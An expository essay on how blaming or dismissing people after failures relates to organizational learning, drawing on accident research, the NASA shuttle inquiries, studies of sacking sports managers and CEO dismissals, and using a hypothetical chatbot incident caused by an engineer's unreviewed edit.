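# Blame after AI incidents and its effect on organizational learning

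## What it means to blame someone for an incident, and how an organization learns from one

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it, or in which an operator loses control of its own system. Afterwards, the developer can punish the people involved, change the conditions that let the failure happen, or do both. People who study accidents in aviation, medicine and heavy industry have long suspected that punishment tends to replace fixing those conditions, because the pressure to make changes eases once someone leaves. Most of the evidence on whether they are right, and for which kinds of failure, comes from fields much older than AI.

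Suppose an engineer at an AI company edits the instructions that steer a health chatbot to make its answers shorter. The edit also removes warnings about dangerous drug combinations, and over a weekend several users end up in hospital. Nobody else checked the edit before it went live, because the company didn't require it. On Monday the chief executive can dismiss her, require a second person to approve every such edit, or do both. Dismissing her takes an afternoon and everyone can see it, whereas the review rule would slightly slow every later edit and few people outside the company would ever notice it.

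### Cause, blame, accountability and punishment

Saying that the engineer is to blame might mean only that her edit caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), a survey of the philosophical literature, sets this causal sense aside because it also applies to a hurricane that wrecks a harbor. Blame between people is a response to a moral agent for something wrong or bad in her actions, attitudes or character. Philosophers disagree about what the response consists of (a judgment, an emotion such as resentment, a change in the relationship, a protest), but many of them separate judging someone blameworthy from blaming her. A manager can conclude that the engineer was careless and hold nothing against her. It also seems possible to keep blaming someone you know is innocent. A company can forgive the engineer and still acknowledge that her edit caused the harm.

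Accountability is different from blame. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that sanctions must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information, but the forum doesn't have to impose them. So if the engineer explains her edit to a panel that could discipline her, she has been held accountable even if the panel decides not to. Organizations can be actors too. The company may still have to explain to a regulator why it had no review rule, even if it dismisses the engineer.

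Punishing someone means taking something away from her, such as pay, access or her job, because of what she did. It can happen without accountability. If the chief executive fires the engineer before anyone has asked why she made the edit, the company has punished her without hearing her account, and it may have lost its best witness.

Scapegoating is blaming or removing a person for a failure mainly caused by things that person did not control. A scapegoat may be partly at fault. The engineer did make the edit, and perhaps she should have tested it. She becomes a scapegoat if the company presents her as the explanation when the main cause was the missing review, which was never hers to introduce. People will disagree about whether a failure was mainly caused by things outside a person's control, and nobody can settle that before an inquiry into the causes.

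### Two ways to explain an error

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, described two approaches to mistakes in hazardous work. The person approach focuses on the person closest to the harm, such as a nurse or a pilot, and attributes the unsafe act to forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or recklessness. Its remedies are discipline, retraining, threats of litigation, posters that appeal to fear, and more written procedures. The system approach assumes that people will err even in the best organizations, and it treats their errors as consequences of conditions in the system they work in. An investigator who takes this approach cares less about who made the mistake than about how and why the defenses failed.

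Reason pictured those defenses as slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures each stop most hazards, but each has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually gets through only when the holes in many layers briefly line up. Active failures, meaning the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system, make holes that rarely last long. Latent conditions are weaknesses in design, staffing, incentives or procedure that exist before the final error and make it more likely or more harmful. Designers, procedure writers and senior managers create them, sometimes through sensible decisions, and they can lie dormant for years. In the chatbot case, the edit is the active failure. The missing review is a latent condition, and so, perhaps, is a deadline that left no time for testing. The company could have found either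 of these conditions at any time before the incident.

Reason's case against the person approach rests largely on the observation that mishaps fall into patterns. The same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, and often the best people make the worst mistakes. If that holds for the chatbot company, replacing the engineer with someone equally good leaves the next incident about as likely as before. Reason cites aviation maintenance, where by one count some 90% of quality lapses were blameless. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of research on learning from failure, cites a similar finding from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Earlier inquiries had attributed 70% to 80% of a set of industrial accidents to operator error, and a re-examination lowered the share to between 30% and 40%. Even by the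 lower figure, operators caused many of the accidents. Both figures also depend on a judgment about where an operator's part ends, and neither is evidence of which approach leads to fewer accidents.

Reason thought that some unsafe acts are egregious and deserve blame, but also that people report mistakes only where they trust the response. That trust requires what he called a just culture, a shared understanding of which acts deserve blame. As a policy, a just culture treats honest error, risky choice and deliberate or reckless violation differently, and punishes mainly the last. The chatbot company would have to find out what the engineer knew, because the same harm to users could result from any of the three. If she never noticed that the warnings were gone, she made an honest error. If she noticed but shipped the edit anyway because she expected few people to ask about drugs over a weekend,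 she made a risky choice. If she switched off a mandatory safety test to get the edit out, she committed a violation.

### What counts as learning, and how to measure it

Dismissing the engineer changes who works at the company. In *Organizational learning research*, Argote (2011) defines organizational learning as a change in an organization's knowledge that comes from experience. She adds that other members must be able to reach the knowledge after the individual leaves, through tools, routines, social networks, or a shared sense of who knows what. After an incident, organizational learning means a lasting change in how the organization works that makes a similar failure less likely. By that standard, what the engineer learned is not yet organizational knowledge, and the company loses it if she leaves before anyone writes it down. A compulsory review would still apply to a successor who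 had never heard of the incident.

For this kind of learning to happen, someone has to notice the failure, analyze its causes, look for a solution and put it in place. Learning can stall at any of these steps. Dahlin and colleagues group the influences on these steps into opportunity (information and time), motivation and ability. They conclude from the studies they reviewed that punitive leaders and organizations weaken motivation.

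Researchers have several ways to tell whether an organization has learned, all of them imperfect. The most direct is to check whether the same kind of failure happens again. But serious failures are rare, so a year without one may be luck, and the definition of a failure can change over time. Dahlin and colleagues quote an estimate that the risk of dying from a hospital error had risen by 350%, then add that part of the rise comes from new definitions and better measurement. Counting reports of errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) yields far more data, but a rise may mean that people made more mistakes or that they were more candid about the same number. Researchers can also count the changes an organization makes, such as new rules, tools and procedures. These changes at least show effort, but an organization can make many of them without addressing the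 cause of the failure.

Luck makes all of these measures harder to interpret. Dahlin and colleagues call a faulty process that happens to end well a "spurious success" and a sound process that ends badly a "spurious failure". The chatbot company may have shipped hundreds of unreviewed edits before the bad one, and each would have looked like evidence that review was unnecessary.

### The substitution claim in four parts

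The substitution claim is that punishing a person makes it less likely that anyone fixes the causes of a failure. People who make it often have several different things in mind:

- (a) Removing the person does not improve later results.
- (b) Removing the person lowers the chance that the organization fixes the causes.
- (c) People who expect punishment report fewer errors and near misses.
- (d) Organizations that receive fewer reports learn more slowly.

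Only (b) describes substitution in the strict sense. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), from the official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, describes how it might work. Investigators stop at a technical flaw and an individual's error. The organization fixes the part and replaces or retrains the individual. It then makes a further mistake, "the belief that the problem is solved".

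Parts (c) and (d) describe a slower way to reach the same result, through incidents that have not happened yet. The engineer's colleagues see her leave, and the next one who notices a missing warning restores it without telling anyone. Dahlin and colleagues find that non-reporting is a serious problem in health care, often because staff do not trust managers to look for the true causes. The same review cites a study of 33 organizations in which people were more likely to report accidents when their supervisors enforced safety policies, so strictness does not necessarily discourage reporting. As for (d), a company learns nothing from reports that no one has time to read.

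Part (a) is about results, and it can be true while (b) is false. Suppose the company fires the engineer and introduces compulsory review in the same week. Harmful edits become rarer because reviewers catch them. The firing contributed nothing, just as (a) predicts, yet it did not get in the way of the repair. (An observer could easily credit the firing with the improvement. More ordinary results tend to follow an unusually bad run whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean.)

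Something similar happened at NASA on a much larger scale after the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission found that project managers at one NASA center had failed to pass on safety information. The commission suggested changing personnel, organization, indoctrination, or all three. NASA appointed new directors at three centers. It also took 32 months to redesign and requalify the booster rocket, moved control of the shuttle program to headquarters, and set up a safety office, though without the direct authority the commission had recommended. NASA changed its leadership and made structural repairs together, which does not look like (b).

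The improvement did not last. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident, so a count of repeat accidents would have looked excellent until *Columbia* was lost in 2003. By then, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, schedule pressure, a silent safety program and a relaxed attitude to unexpected damage had all returned. The Board attributed this to budget limits, cuts in safety staff and a culture that had persisted under the new directors. It warned that retirements, resignations and transfers alone could not solve NASA's problems, but added that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions. This history fits (a) fairly well, but it cannot settle the matter because it covers only one agency and nobody knows how NASA would have fared under the old directors.

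### The case for dismissal

Some of the sharpest criticism of "no blame" comes from inside the patient-safety movement. *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules*, by the physician Robert Wachter (2009), argues that balancing "no blame" with individual accountability will save lives. *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) suggests penalties, mostly suspension of the right to practice in the hospital, for clinicians who repeatedly ignore established rules such as hand hygiene. In MDedge's *More accountability needed to improve patient safety*, Wachter agrees that "no blame" suits innocent slips, which he thinks account for most errors. But hand-washing rates were around 50%, and he did not believe this was fully a systems problem. It is reasonable to use penalties to deter a doctor who knows the rule and can follow it in seconds,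 but skips it because nothing ever happens to doctors who skip it.

Prosecutors make a broader argument. The US Department of Justice's *Individual Accountability*, which explains a 2015 policy on corporate wrongdoing, lists deterrence among its reasons for pursuing individuals, along with placing responsibility on the right people and maintaining public confidence in the justice system. It also argues that individual accountability gives companies an incentive to change their behavior. This is close to the opposite of (b), because it treats punishing people as part of repairing the causes. However, the department is writing about crime, and a person who pays a bribe knows what she is doing. Fear of dismissal might make an engineer check her work twice, but it can do little about a mistake she doesn't know she is making.

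Dismissal can also remove someone who cannot do the job safely or will not follow its rules. An organization that keeps such a person on for fear of scapegoating them leaves a known hazard in place. In Reason's terms, a manager who knowingly leaves that person in charge of a dangerous system has created a latent condition, and removing the person corrects it.

Another argument for replacing people after an incident is that newcomers have no past decisions to defend. In their review, Dahlin and colleagues describe how established routines obstruct change, and how groups sometimes shift responsibility and find reasons to defend the mechanism that failed. This seems a better argument for replacing leaders than engineers, because leaders control the conditions under which everyone else works, though NASA's experience suggests that even new leaders may not be enough. Dahlin and colleagues also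 cite a 1984 study of chief executives by Gerald Salancik and James Meindl. When the executives attributed poor results to causes inside the firm, even where an outside cause was clearly at work, their firms performed better afterwards. This is evidence in favor of taking responsibility for a failure, which a leader can do without resigning.

Dismissing someone may also restore public trust. Users who were hospitalized may reasonably want someone held accountable, and Bovens counts calls for a minister's resignation among the ordinary consequences of political accountability. But if a dismissal persuades the public to return to a chatbot that still has no review process, the restored trust is dangerous.

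These arguments are weak for the engineer in the example. She broke no rule, nothing suggests that she is unfit, and she did not set the review policy. The arguments would have force if, for example, she had bypassed a mandatory test, or if the person facing dismissal were an executive who had scrapped the review rule over his staff's objections.

An outsider who learns only that someone has lost a job cannot tell these situations apart. They also need to know whom the organization blamed or removed, what caused the failure, whether the organization changed that cause, and whether the failure happened again. These questions apply as well to a football club that sacks its manager as to an AI laboratory, but some of the answers are less reliable than others. Organizations often announce departures but disclose less about causes, and a failure that has not recurred after six months may still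 recur later.

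## Baseball and football: sacking the manager after a losing run

Professional sports clubs often dismiss their managers, and their results are public, so researchers can compare hundreds of teams before and after a dismissal. This makes sport a good place to test part (a) of the substitution claim, that removing a person does not improve later results.

Grusky (1963) chose baseball for *Managerial Succession and Organizational Effectiveness* because the teams had the same goal, similar sizes and the same chain of authority, and because each held one person, the field manager, responsible for results. Football (soccer) offers many more cases. *Dust in the Wind* (van Ours, 2026) reports that over seven seasons in the top Dutch league, about a quarter of managers lost their jobs before the season ended. *Effects of changing the head coach on soccer team's performance* (Sousa, Clemente and colleagues,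 2023) cites a count from Brazil's top league, where clubs dismissed 87 of 120 head coaches mid-season between 2012 and 2017.

### Three theories of what a sacking does

Grusky counted the managerial changes at sixteen baseball teams in 1921–41 and 1951–58 and compared them with the teams' final standings. Teams that changed managers more often tended to finish lower. The rank correlation between changes and success was −0.40 in the first period and −0.60 in the second, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Eight teams changed managers much more often in the second period than in the first, and all eight fell in the standings. The two teams that changed managers less often rose.

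The common-sense explanation is that losing causes firing. Clubs and fans usually add a second step, that the new manager will win more.

Grusky thought that firing also causes losing, in what he called a vicious circle. In his account, a losing team draws smaller crowds and earns less money, so the owners come under pressure and replace the manager. The new manager brings different tactics and perhaps different coaches and players, which unsettles working relationships and lowers morale, and the team loses more. After several changes, the players expect the next manager to go too, and some start to challenge his authority. Grusky acknowledged that his data showed only an association and could not establish which way the causation ran. Other factors clearly mattered too. The Philadelphia Athletics finished around fifth of eight on average in the first period but never changed manager, no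 doubt partly because the manager, Connie Mack, owned the club.

William Gamson and Norman Scotch replied in 1964 with a third theory, also based on baseball records. They argued that changing the manager makes no difference on average, because results depend mainly on the players' talent. In a passage that van Ours quotes, they called the sacking a "convenient, anxiety-reducing act" that everyone involved takes for an improvement. It appeases the spectators and may draw attention away from the owner's failings. They named this "ritual scapegoating". In *Usefulness of Dismissing and Changing the Coach in Professional Soccer* (2011), Heuer, Müller and colleagues re-examined Gamson and Scotch's evidence and concluded that it did not clearly support any of the theories.

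Grusky had noticed something similar. Tom Yawkey, the owner of the Boston Red Sox, gave in to public criticism and replaced his manager and close friend, Mike Higgins. He kept Higgins at the club as a "troubleshooter" and rehired him as manager when the team did no better under his successor. Other clubs often hired managers whom their rivals had fired, and Grusky took this as a sign that the managers' supposed incompetence was partly a pretext for firing them.

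The common-sense theory predicts that results will improve after a sacking, the vicious-circle theory that they will get worse, and the ritual theory that they will follow the course they would have taken anyway. Hill (2009), in *The Effect of Frequent Managerial Turnover on Organizational Performance*, analyzed 25 seasons of baseball and found that teams did worse when they changed managers, and that frequent changes also hurt performance. This fits the vicious-circle theory, but troubled teams are the most likely to change managers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the change from the effect of the trouble.

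Timing further complicates the comparison. *Leadership Succession*, in Ivey Business Journal, summarizes a study by Rowe and colleagues of 60 seasons of North America's National Hockey League. Across 843 team-seasons, teams that changed coaches during a season did significantly worse that season than teams that did not. Teams that changed coaches between seasons did neither better nor worse, and teams that had changed during the previous season did better. Rowe and colleagues' explanation is that a coach who arrives mid-season can watch the players under pressure before rebuilding the team over the summer, while one who arrives in the summer has to rebuild without having seen them compete.

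That may be right, but the same pattern could appear even if coaches made no difference. When a team fires its coach, that season's record includes the losing run that got him fired, so it will tend to be poor whatever his successor does. The better record a year later may be partly a return to normal. Rowe and colleagues adjusted for the previous season's record, among many other things, but that record often understates the ability of a team that fires its coach.

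### Why results improve after a sacking anyway

Suppose a football team earns 1.4 points a match in the long run, about average for the Dutch league, where a win is worth three points and a draw one. Then it draws three and loses three of its next six matches, earning only 0.5 points a match, and the board sacks the manager. Under his successor the team goes back to earning 1.4. Anyone who compares the two periods will see a gain of 0.9 points a match and will probably credit the new manager. But the team would have returned to 1.4 under the old manager too, so the sacking had no effect.

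Results tend to improve after a very bad run even if the club keeps its manager, an effect called regression to the mean. A very bad run usually involves some bad luck, such as a shot that hits the post or a series of strong opponents, and there is no reason for the bad luck to continue. Boards tend to sack managers just after the worst results, so they can expect better ones either way. Heuer and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary league in which teams throw dice and a club dismisses its coach after two ones in a row. Every team averages 3.5, so the club's throws average 3.5 again after each dismissal, which looks like a remarkable recovery.

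A similar pattern appeared in real matches from the Bundesliga, Germany's top league. Teams that were about to dismiss their coach had an average goal difference of about −0.5 a match, which fell to −1.3 in the last two matches before the dismissal. Afterwards it was about −0.25. A board that saw only its own club's results would have little reason to doubt that the change had worked.

To find out whether the dismissal helped, a researcher needs to compare the team with others that had an equally bad run but did not dismiss their coach at that point. If those teams also go from 0.5 points a match to 1.4, the dismissal made no difference. If they recover only to 1.2, the dismissal added 0.2 points a match.

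### What the comparison groups show

Heuer and colleagues found 361 mid-season dismissals in the 46 Bundesliga seasons from 1963/64 to 2008/09. They kept the 154 in which the team had played at least ten matches before the change and ten after it. For each dismissal, they found about 100 comparison teams with a similar goal difference at the same stage of a season. They measured goal difference rather than points because it depends less on luck. A 5–0 win and a 1–0 win earn the same points, but the 5–0 win is stronger evidence that a team is good.

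Over the next ten matches, the teams with a new coach had an average goal difference of −0.257 a match and the comparison teams −0.287. The gap of 0.030 goals a match is smaller than its statistical error of 0.046. Even if the true effect were 0.076, the sum of the gap and its error, it would add only about 1.3 goals over half a season. The gap in points was 0.018 a match, also well within the error. Heuer and colleagues also looked at 141 changes of coach during the summer break and found no effect.

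An average effect of zero could hide large gains at some clubs and large losses at others. If so, results should have varied more among the teams that changed coaches than among the comparison teams. Heuer and colleagues found no clear sign of this, though they could not rule out that half the dismissals helped by about 0.2 goals a match and the other half hurt by as much.

Comparing clubs that sacked their coach only with clubs that kept theirs makes keeping the coach look better than it is. A club whose results stay bad will often sack its coach a few weeks later and so drop out of the comparison group, which leaves mostly clubs that recovered. Heuer and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving in the clubs that changed coach later.

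Van Ours and van Tuijl (2016), in *In-Season Head-Coach Dismissals and the Performance of Professional Football Teams*, used bookmakers' odds to allow for the strength of opponents, since a team that loses to the three best clubs in the league has not necessarily done worse than expected. They converted the odds for each match into expected points and tracked how far each team had fallen short. Over 14 Dutch seasons, teams did better after replacing their coach, but so did a comparison group of teams in a similar position that kept theirs.

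In his 2026 study, van Ours repeated the exercise with 31 Dutch replacements from more recent seasons. He compared each with a different season in which the same club had been equally disappointing but kept its manager. Clubs earned 0.21 more points a match after replacing their manager, and 0.38 more after the matching point in the season when they kept him. The difference is not statistically significant, so it does not show that sacking does harm. A club may also have kept its manager because its results picked up, which is a weakness that Heuer and colleagues tried to avoid. With only 31 cases, the study cannot rule out a benefit of 0.1 points a match.

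A larger study by van Ours, *For What It's Worth* (2025), covers 264 manager replacements in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Where a team's recent results had been no better than its play deserved, results improved after the change by between 0.24 points a match (France) and 0.42 (Germany). But clubs did not recover the points they had already lost. English clubs were on average 4.2 points behind the bookmakers' expectations when they replaced their manager, and still 4.2 points behind at the end of the season. Regression to the mean would produce this result, because a team whose luck returns to normal does not get its lost points back. This is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide, because the bookmakers knew about the new manager, and if they expected him to help, they had already allowed for it in their odds.

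### Bad luck and bad play

These averages mix managers who were doing a poor job with managers who were merely unlucky. Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, tried to separate them using expected goals, a statistic that gives each shot a probability of going in, based on thousands of earlier shots from similar positions and situations. A team that keeps losing has probably been unlucky if it creates good chances and concedes few, but has probably played badly if it creates little.

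Flepp and Franck applied this to five seasons in Europe's top five leagues. When a club dismissed its coach after bad play, which they called a wise dismissal, its results improved more than those of comparable clubs that made no change. When a club dismissed its coach after bad luck, results recovered, but they would have recovered anyway. So part (a) is too sweeping. Removing someone can improve results if that person was part of the cause, and a board can partly judge this beforehand by looking at how the team played as well as at the scores.

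Boards do not seem to look much beyond recent results. In all five leagues, van Ours found that poor results in the previous three matches made a replacement more likely, even after he allowed for how the whole season had gone. The quality of play in those matches, measured by expected goals, had a clear effect only in Germany. He calls this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of its quality. Dutch clubs did somewhat better, because they took into account the quality of play over the whole season, though not in the last few matches. Hiring seems to work in much the same way. Strang and Patterson (2014), in *Asymmetries in Experiential and Vicarious Feedback*, found that a baseball manager's record affects both his chance of being fired and how quickly another club hires him.

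The chatbot company in the earlier example could make the same mistake. It would be judging the engineer by the outcome if it dismissed her because users ended up in hospital but ignored colleagues whose equally unchecked edits caused no harm.

### Studies that find a benefit

Sousa and colleagues reviewed 24 football studies and found no consensus on whether changing the manager helps. Some report a small short-term improvement, and others little or none. A few find harm. In Argentina, for example, 420 mid-season changes over twenty seasons tended to leave teams worse off, especially away from home.

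Several of the favorable results come from comparing the same team before and after a coaching change, and regression to the mean could explain much of the gain. Gómez and colleagues examined 411 coaching changes in Europe's top five leagues, in research that James Cook University publicized. Teams did significantly better at first under a new coach, but the gain declined after about ten matches. In *The effect of mid-season coach turnover on running match performance* (2022), Radzimiński and colleagues found that Polish teams with a new coach ran more and got better results, but the improvement in results disappeared within five to ten games. Teams that kept their coach throughout earned the most points, though successful teams have little reason to change coaches.

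Bryson and colleagues studied more than 1,300 dismissals in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, but their results are harder to interpret. Sousa and colleagues report that the study found a small but significant gain, only at clubs that then kept the new coach. Clubs tend to keep a coach who is winning, so the gain may partly reflect which coaches were kept. Van Ours describes the published version, *Special Ones?* (Bryson, Buraimo and colleagues, 2024), as finding no effect on average.

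The strongest evidence against the ritual theory comes from Zart and Güllich. *In-season head-coach changes have positive short- and long-term effects* (2022) compares 149 changes in the top English, German and Spanish leagues with matched teams that kept their coach. Results jumped in the first match under the new coach and stayed higher for up to 16 rounds. They also rose above the level from before the slump, which is more than a simple return to normal would produce. Zart and Güllich suggest that some coaches hold their teams back and that the players benefit when they leave. This result deserves weight because choosing only clubs that kept their coach for comparison would, if anything, make a change look less useful. But the large effects they report compare teams before and after a change, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. The earlier level may also have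 been too low a standard. In the Bundesliga data, 82% of the teams that dismissed a coach fell short of expectations over the whole season, so some of them were probably underperforming well before the final slump.

Whether a new manager appears to help a baseball team can depend on the standard of comparison. Paine (2026), in *Maybe The New-Manager Bounce Is Real After All*, looked at teams that had changed managers before their 100th game in full seasons since 1994. He used Elo ratings, which estimate a team's strength and change after every game. After the first month under a new manager, the teams won 47.9% of their games, while teams with similar ratings at the time of the change could expect to win 45.8%. Over the rest of a season, that is one or two extra wins. When Paine used the teams' preseason ratings instead, the difference disappeared.

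The average effect of a mid-season sacking seems to be close to zero. There may be a modest gain in some settings, and probably a larger one where the manager was the problem. Managers can still matter. Van Ours cites German research in which the best managers earned considerably more points than the worst. But a club that sacks its manager mid-season has to choose from the few who are out of work, and the successor inherits the same players.

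A new manager may also help in one way and hurt in another, because players try harder to impress him but he knows less than his predecessor about who should do what. Henriques Pereira, Dietl and colleagues (2025), in *New brooms sweep clean, old brooms know the corners*, found evidence of both effects. New managers changed people's roles, effort rose and the quality of work fell. A German study in the review by Sousa and colleagues found a gain only in teams whose players were of similar ability. Many players in such a team can hope to win a place under a new manager, but in an uneven team the best players will be chosen whoever is in charge.

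### Why boards do it anyway

A board may have good reason to sack a manager even if it does not expect the average result to improve. Van Ours gives a simple model. Suppose managers' ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a club needs at least 0.6 to avoid disaster, such as relegation to a lower division. Its current manager has an ability of 0.55 and is certain to fail. A new one would be slightly worse on average, at 0.5, but would have a 40% chance of reaching 0.6, so the club should replace the manager.

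Directors also sack managers because they face more blame for doing nothing. As van Ours describes it, directors who replace the manager look wise if results improve, and if results stay bad, at least they tried. If they keep him and results get worse, everyone says they should have acted, while hardly anyone notices if results improve. In Erasmus School of Economics' *Sacking a manager mid-season usually pointless, says Jan van Ours* (2026), he sums up the directors' view: "It is worse to do nothing." The same incentive would apply to any organization whose public can see a dismissal more easily than it can judge the causes of a failure.

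### How far the comparison with accidents goes

A losing run differs from an accident because one team's win is another's defeat. If every club corrected all its weaknesses, the clubs together would still lose as often as before, whereas hospitals and AI developers can all become safer at once. They also have far fewer serious failures to learn from. A football club plays more than 30 league matches a season, and a return to normal results shows up within weeks. A developer that has one serious incident every two years might need a decade to find out whether replacing its head of safety made any difference.

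Gambling on a new manager makes sense for a club facing relegation, which has little more to lose because it goes down whether it finishes one point short or ten. The same gamble can be a bad one for an organization that runs a dangerous system, which usually has more to lose. A replacement much worse than the predecessor could cause a much larger accident.

Sport provides almost no evidence on parts (c) and (d), which concern reporting, because even a frightened manager cannot hide a defeat from the board. Dismissal also harms a football manager less than it harms most people. Clubs often keep paying him until his contract ends, and he sometimes finds a job with a rival in the same season.

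These studies also do not test part (b), whether a dismissal takes the place of a repair. They measure points, goals, league positions and sometimes how far the players ran. In the Netherlands the manager picks the team for each match, but a technical director is usually responsible for the squad. If the club keeps losing because the squad is weak, sacking the manager removes someone who did not choose the players. Match results will not show whether the club then changed how it recruits players.

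## Chief executives dismissed after poor results or misconduct

Public companies leave better records than football clubs. Their accounts show profits over many years, stock prices show within days how investors reacted to a dismissal, and penalty databases show whether a company broke the law again. A dismissal can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

Boards forced out about three in ten of the chief executives who left between 2017 and 2025, according to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*. The share was lowest in 2017, at 18.7%, and reached a record high in 2024.

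### Blame for bad luck

A board that wants to judge its chief executive has to separate her work from her luck. Suppose an oil company's shares lose 30% in a year when the price of crude collapses and shares in similar companies lose 25%. Most of the loss has little to do with her, so the board should look mainly at the remaining five percentage points.

Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, tested whether boards make this correction, using 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures at 3,042 companies between 1993 and 2009. They split each company's performance into a part predicted by its industry's performance and a remainder. A fall in the predicted part from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability of a forced departure, though a board that cared only about skill would have ignored that part. The risk rose mostly for chief executives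 who were already doing worse than their peers, and barely rose for those doing better.

Boards could behave like this without mistaking bad luck for bad management. Jenter and Kanaan note that in an industry with only a few companies, a chief executive's decisions may affect her rivals' results as well as her own. A downturn may also call for skills that nobody could observe in good years, so a board learns more about its chief executive in bad times. In an earlier draft, however, they concluded that boards "make systematic mistakes in attributing performance", a line quoted by Fisman and colleagues (2014) in *Governance and CEO Turnover*. Fisman and colleagues suggest that such errors may arise when shareholders strongly influence the decision.

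In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover* (2015), Fee, Hadlock and colleagues dispute the finding that poor industry returns make chief executives more likely to be dismissed. Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so researchers have to guess which departures were forced. A common method counts a departure as forced if the press reported it that way, and otherwise relies largely on whether the executive was under 60. But journalists may be more likely to call a departure forced when results are poor, which would exaggerate the link between poor results and dismissal. A few extreme stock returns can also dominate the estimates. Fee and colleagues varied how they classified departures and handled extreme returns. Nearly all their models showed no convincing effect of industry returns, but poor performance by the company itself predicted departures in every model. They conclude that boards judge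 chief executives relative to their industry, much as they should in theory.

This makes the case that boards punish chief executives for industry-wide slumps look weak. Boards may still punish them for bad luck that affects only their own company, such as a fire at its only factory, because comparing the company's results with the industry's doesn't filter out that luck.

Khanna and Poulsen (1995) concluded that managers who are blamed for financial distress are scapegoats, even though almost everyone assumes that the managers of a bankrupt company ran it badly. In *Managers of Financially Distressed Firms*, they compared companies that filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganizing a bankrupt business, with companies that performed better. In the three years before the filing, managers in the two groups made very similar decisions, and on average investors did not think that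 either group was destroying value. When the failing companies replaced their managers, the stock market did not respond positively, whether the new managers came from inside or outside the company.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two managers can announce the same factory closure and carry it out with very different skill, and investors may fail to notice a bad decision when a company makes it. *Who's to blame?* (Amble, 2010) reports a University of Iowa study that found managers of failed firms less skilled than their peers. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) summarizes Edith Hotchkiss's research on 197 companies that emerged from Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Those that kept their old management in control were more likely to go bankrupt again. If the old managers had merely been unlucky, keeping them should have done no harm, although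 companies that keep their managers may differ in other ways.

Who is dismissed sometimes depends on who has the power to decide. Warren Boeker's *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992), a study of semiconductor companies, found that when results were poor, powerful chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs, and the managers who reported to them were more likely to be replaced. A later dissertation, *Are CFOs Valuable*, finds that chief financial officers (CFOs) in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, tend to lose their jobs after poor results, but it does not attribute this to scapegoating. Powerful CFOs can also push out the chief executive, especially when the company is doing badly, so subordinates are not always the ones dismissed. But where a chief executive controls the response to a failure, an inquiry may well go no higher than the managers who report to her.

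### What kind of misconduct costs the job

Boards differ sharply over whether to dismiss a chief executive after misconduct, and *Organizational Identity Orientation and CEO Dismissal After Corporate Misconduct* (2026) seeks to explain this by how boards interpret what happened. Chief executives were about five times as likely to keep their jobs after a fraud as after a personal scandal, according to the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*. The Florida study, led by Aaron Hill, compared 59 cases of personal misconduct, such as inappropriate relationships, drug incidents and false credentials, with 324 cases of financial misconduct between 1997 and 2020. Hill explained that after a fraud the chief executive can say, "Hey, it wasn't me."

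Dismissing a chief executive who lied about his degree removes the cause of the problem. False accounts, by contrast, usually involve many people, and the chief executive may not have known about them. But he also sets the targets and chooses the people who prepare the accounts. A board that excuses him because he didn't make the entries is applying the person approach that James Reason criticized, which focuses on the individual closest to the harm.

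Boards of American companies that the Environmental Protection Agency punished between 2002 and 2020 were 21.8% more likely to fire the chief executive in the year after the penalty, according to a study described in the University of Georgia's *Toxic CEOs*. In *Bank Misconduct, Board Diversity and CEO Turnover*, Casu, Gallo and colleagues (2022) studied listed European banks between 2009 and 2018 and found that dismissals became more likely after a fine from American regulators, but not during the investigation that led to it. The number of women on the board made no difference, but boards with foreign directors or a wider range of ages seemed more willing to dismiss the chief executive.

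A board that waits for the fine before dismissing a chief executive may be treating her fairly, because an investigation can clear her. But the board then acts when the public learns the outcome, perhaps years after the misconduct, and directors may have known about the underlying weakness long before then.

### What investors reward

Researchers usually measure how investors react to a dismissal by comparing the company's stock return around the announcement with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. They call the difference an abnormal return. Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015), in *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, used this method on companies that changed their chief executive after a material restatement, which is a correction of seriously wrong accounts. Companies that brought in an outsider had an abnormal return of 3.85%. Investors reacted worst when the company appointed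 an interim chief or named no successor.

Gangloff and colleagues distinguish two ways a company can win investors back. It can make a scapegoat of the old chief executive or signal that it is changing. They found that either can work, and that companies that commit to neither do less well. The market's approval is therefore not reliable evidence of reform, because investors also rewarded scapegoating.

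Financial restatements can result from dishonesty or incompetence. Connelly, Ketchen and colleagues (2016), in *Investor perceptions of CEO successor selection*, separated the two in an experiment. Investors judged a series of invented cases, and the researchers inferred from their answers how much weight they gave each detail, a technique called policy capturing. After an integrity failure, investors liked outside and interim successors and disliked insiders. After a competence failure, they still liked outsiders but were ambivalent about insiders and interim successors.

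The distinction makes sense because an insider may have known about or helped with executives' lies, but may understand an honest mistake better than anyone. The two studies' findings differ on interim chiefs. Investors in the experiment welcomed them after an integrity failure, but investors reacted badly to real interim appointments after restatements. One possible reason is that a real board that appoints an interim chief also reveals that it had no successor ready, a detail that an invented case can leave out.

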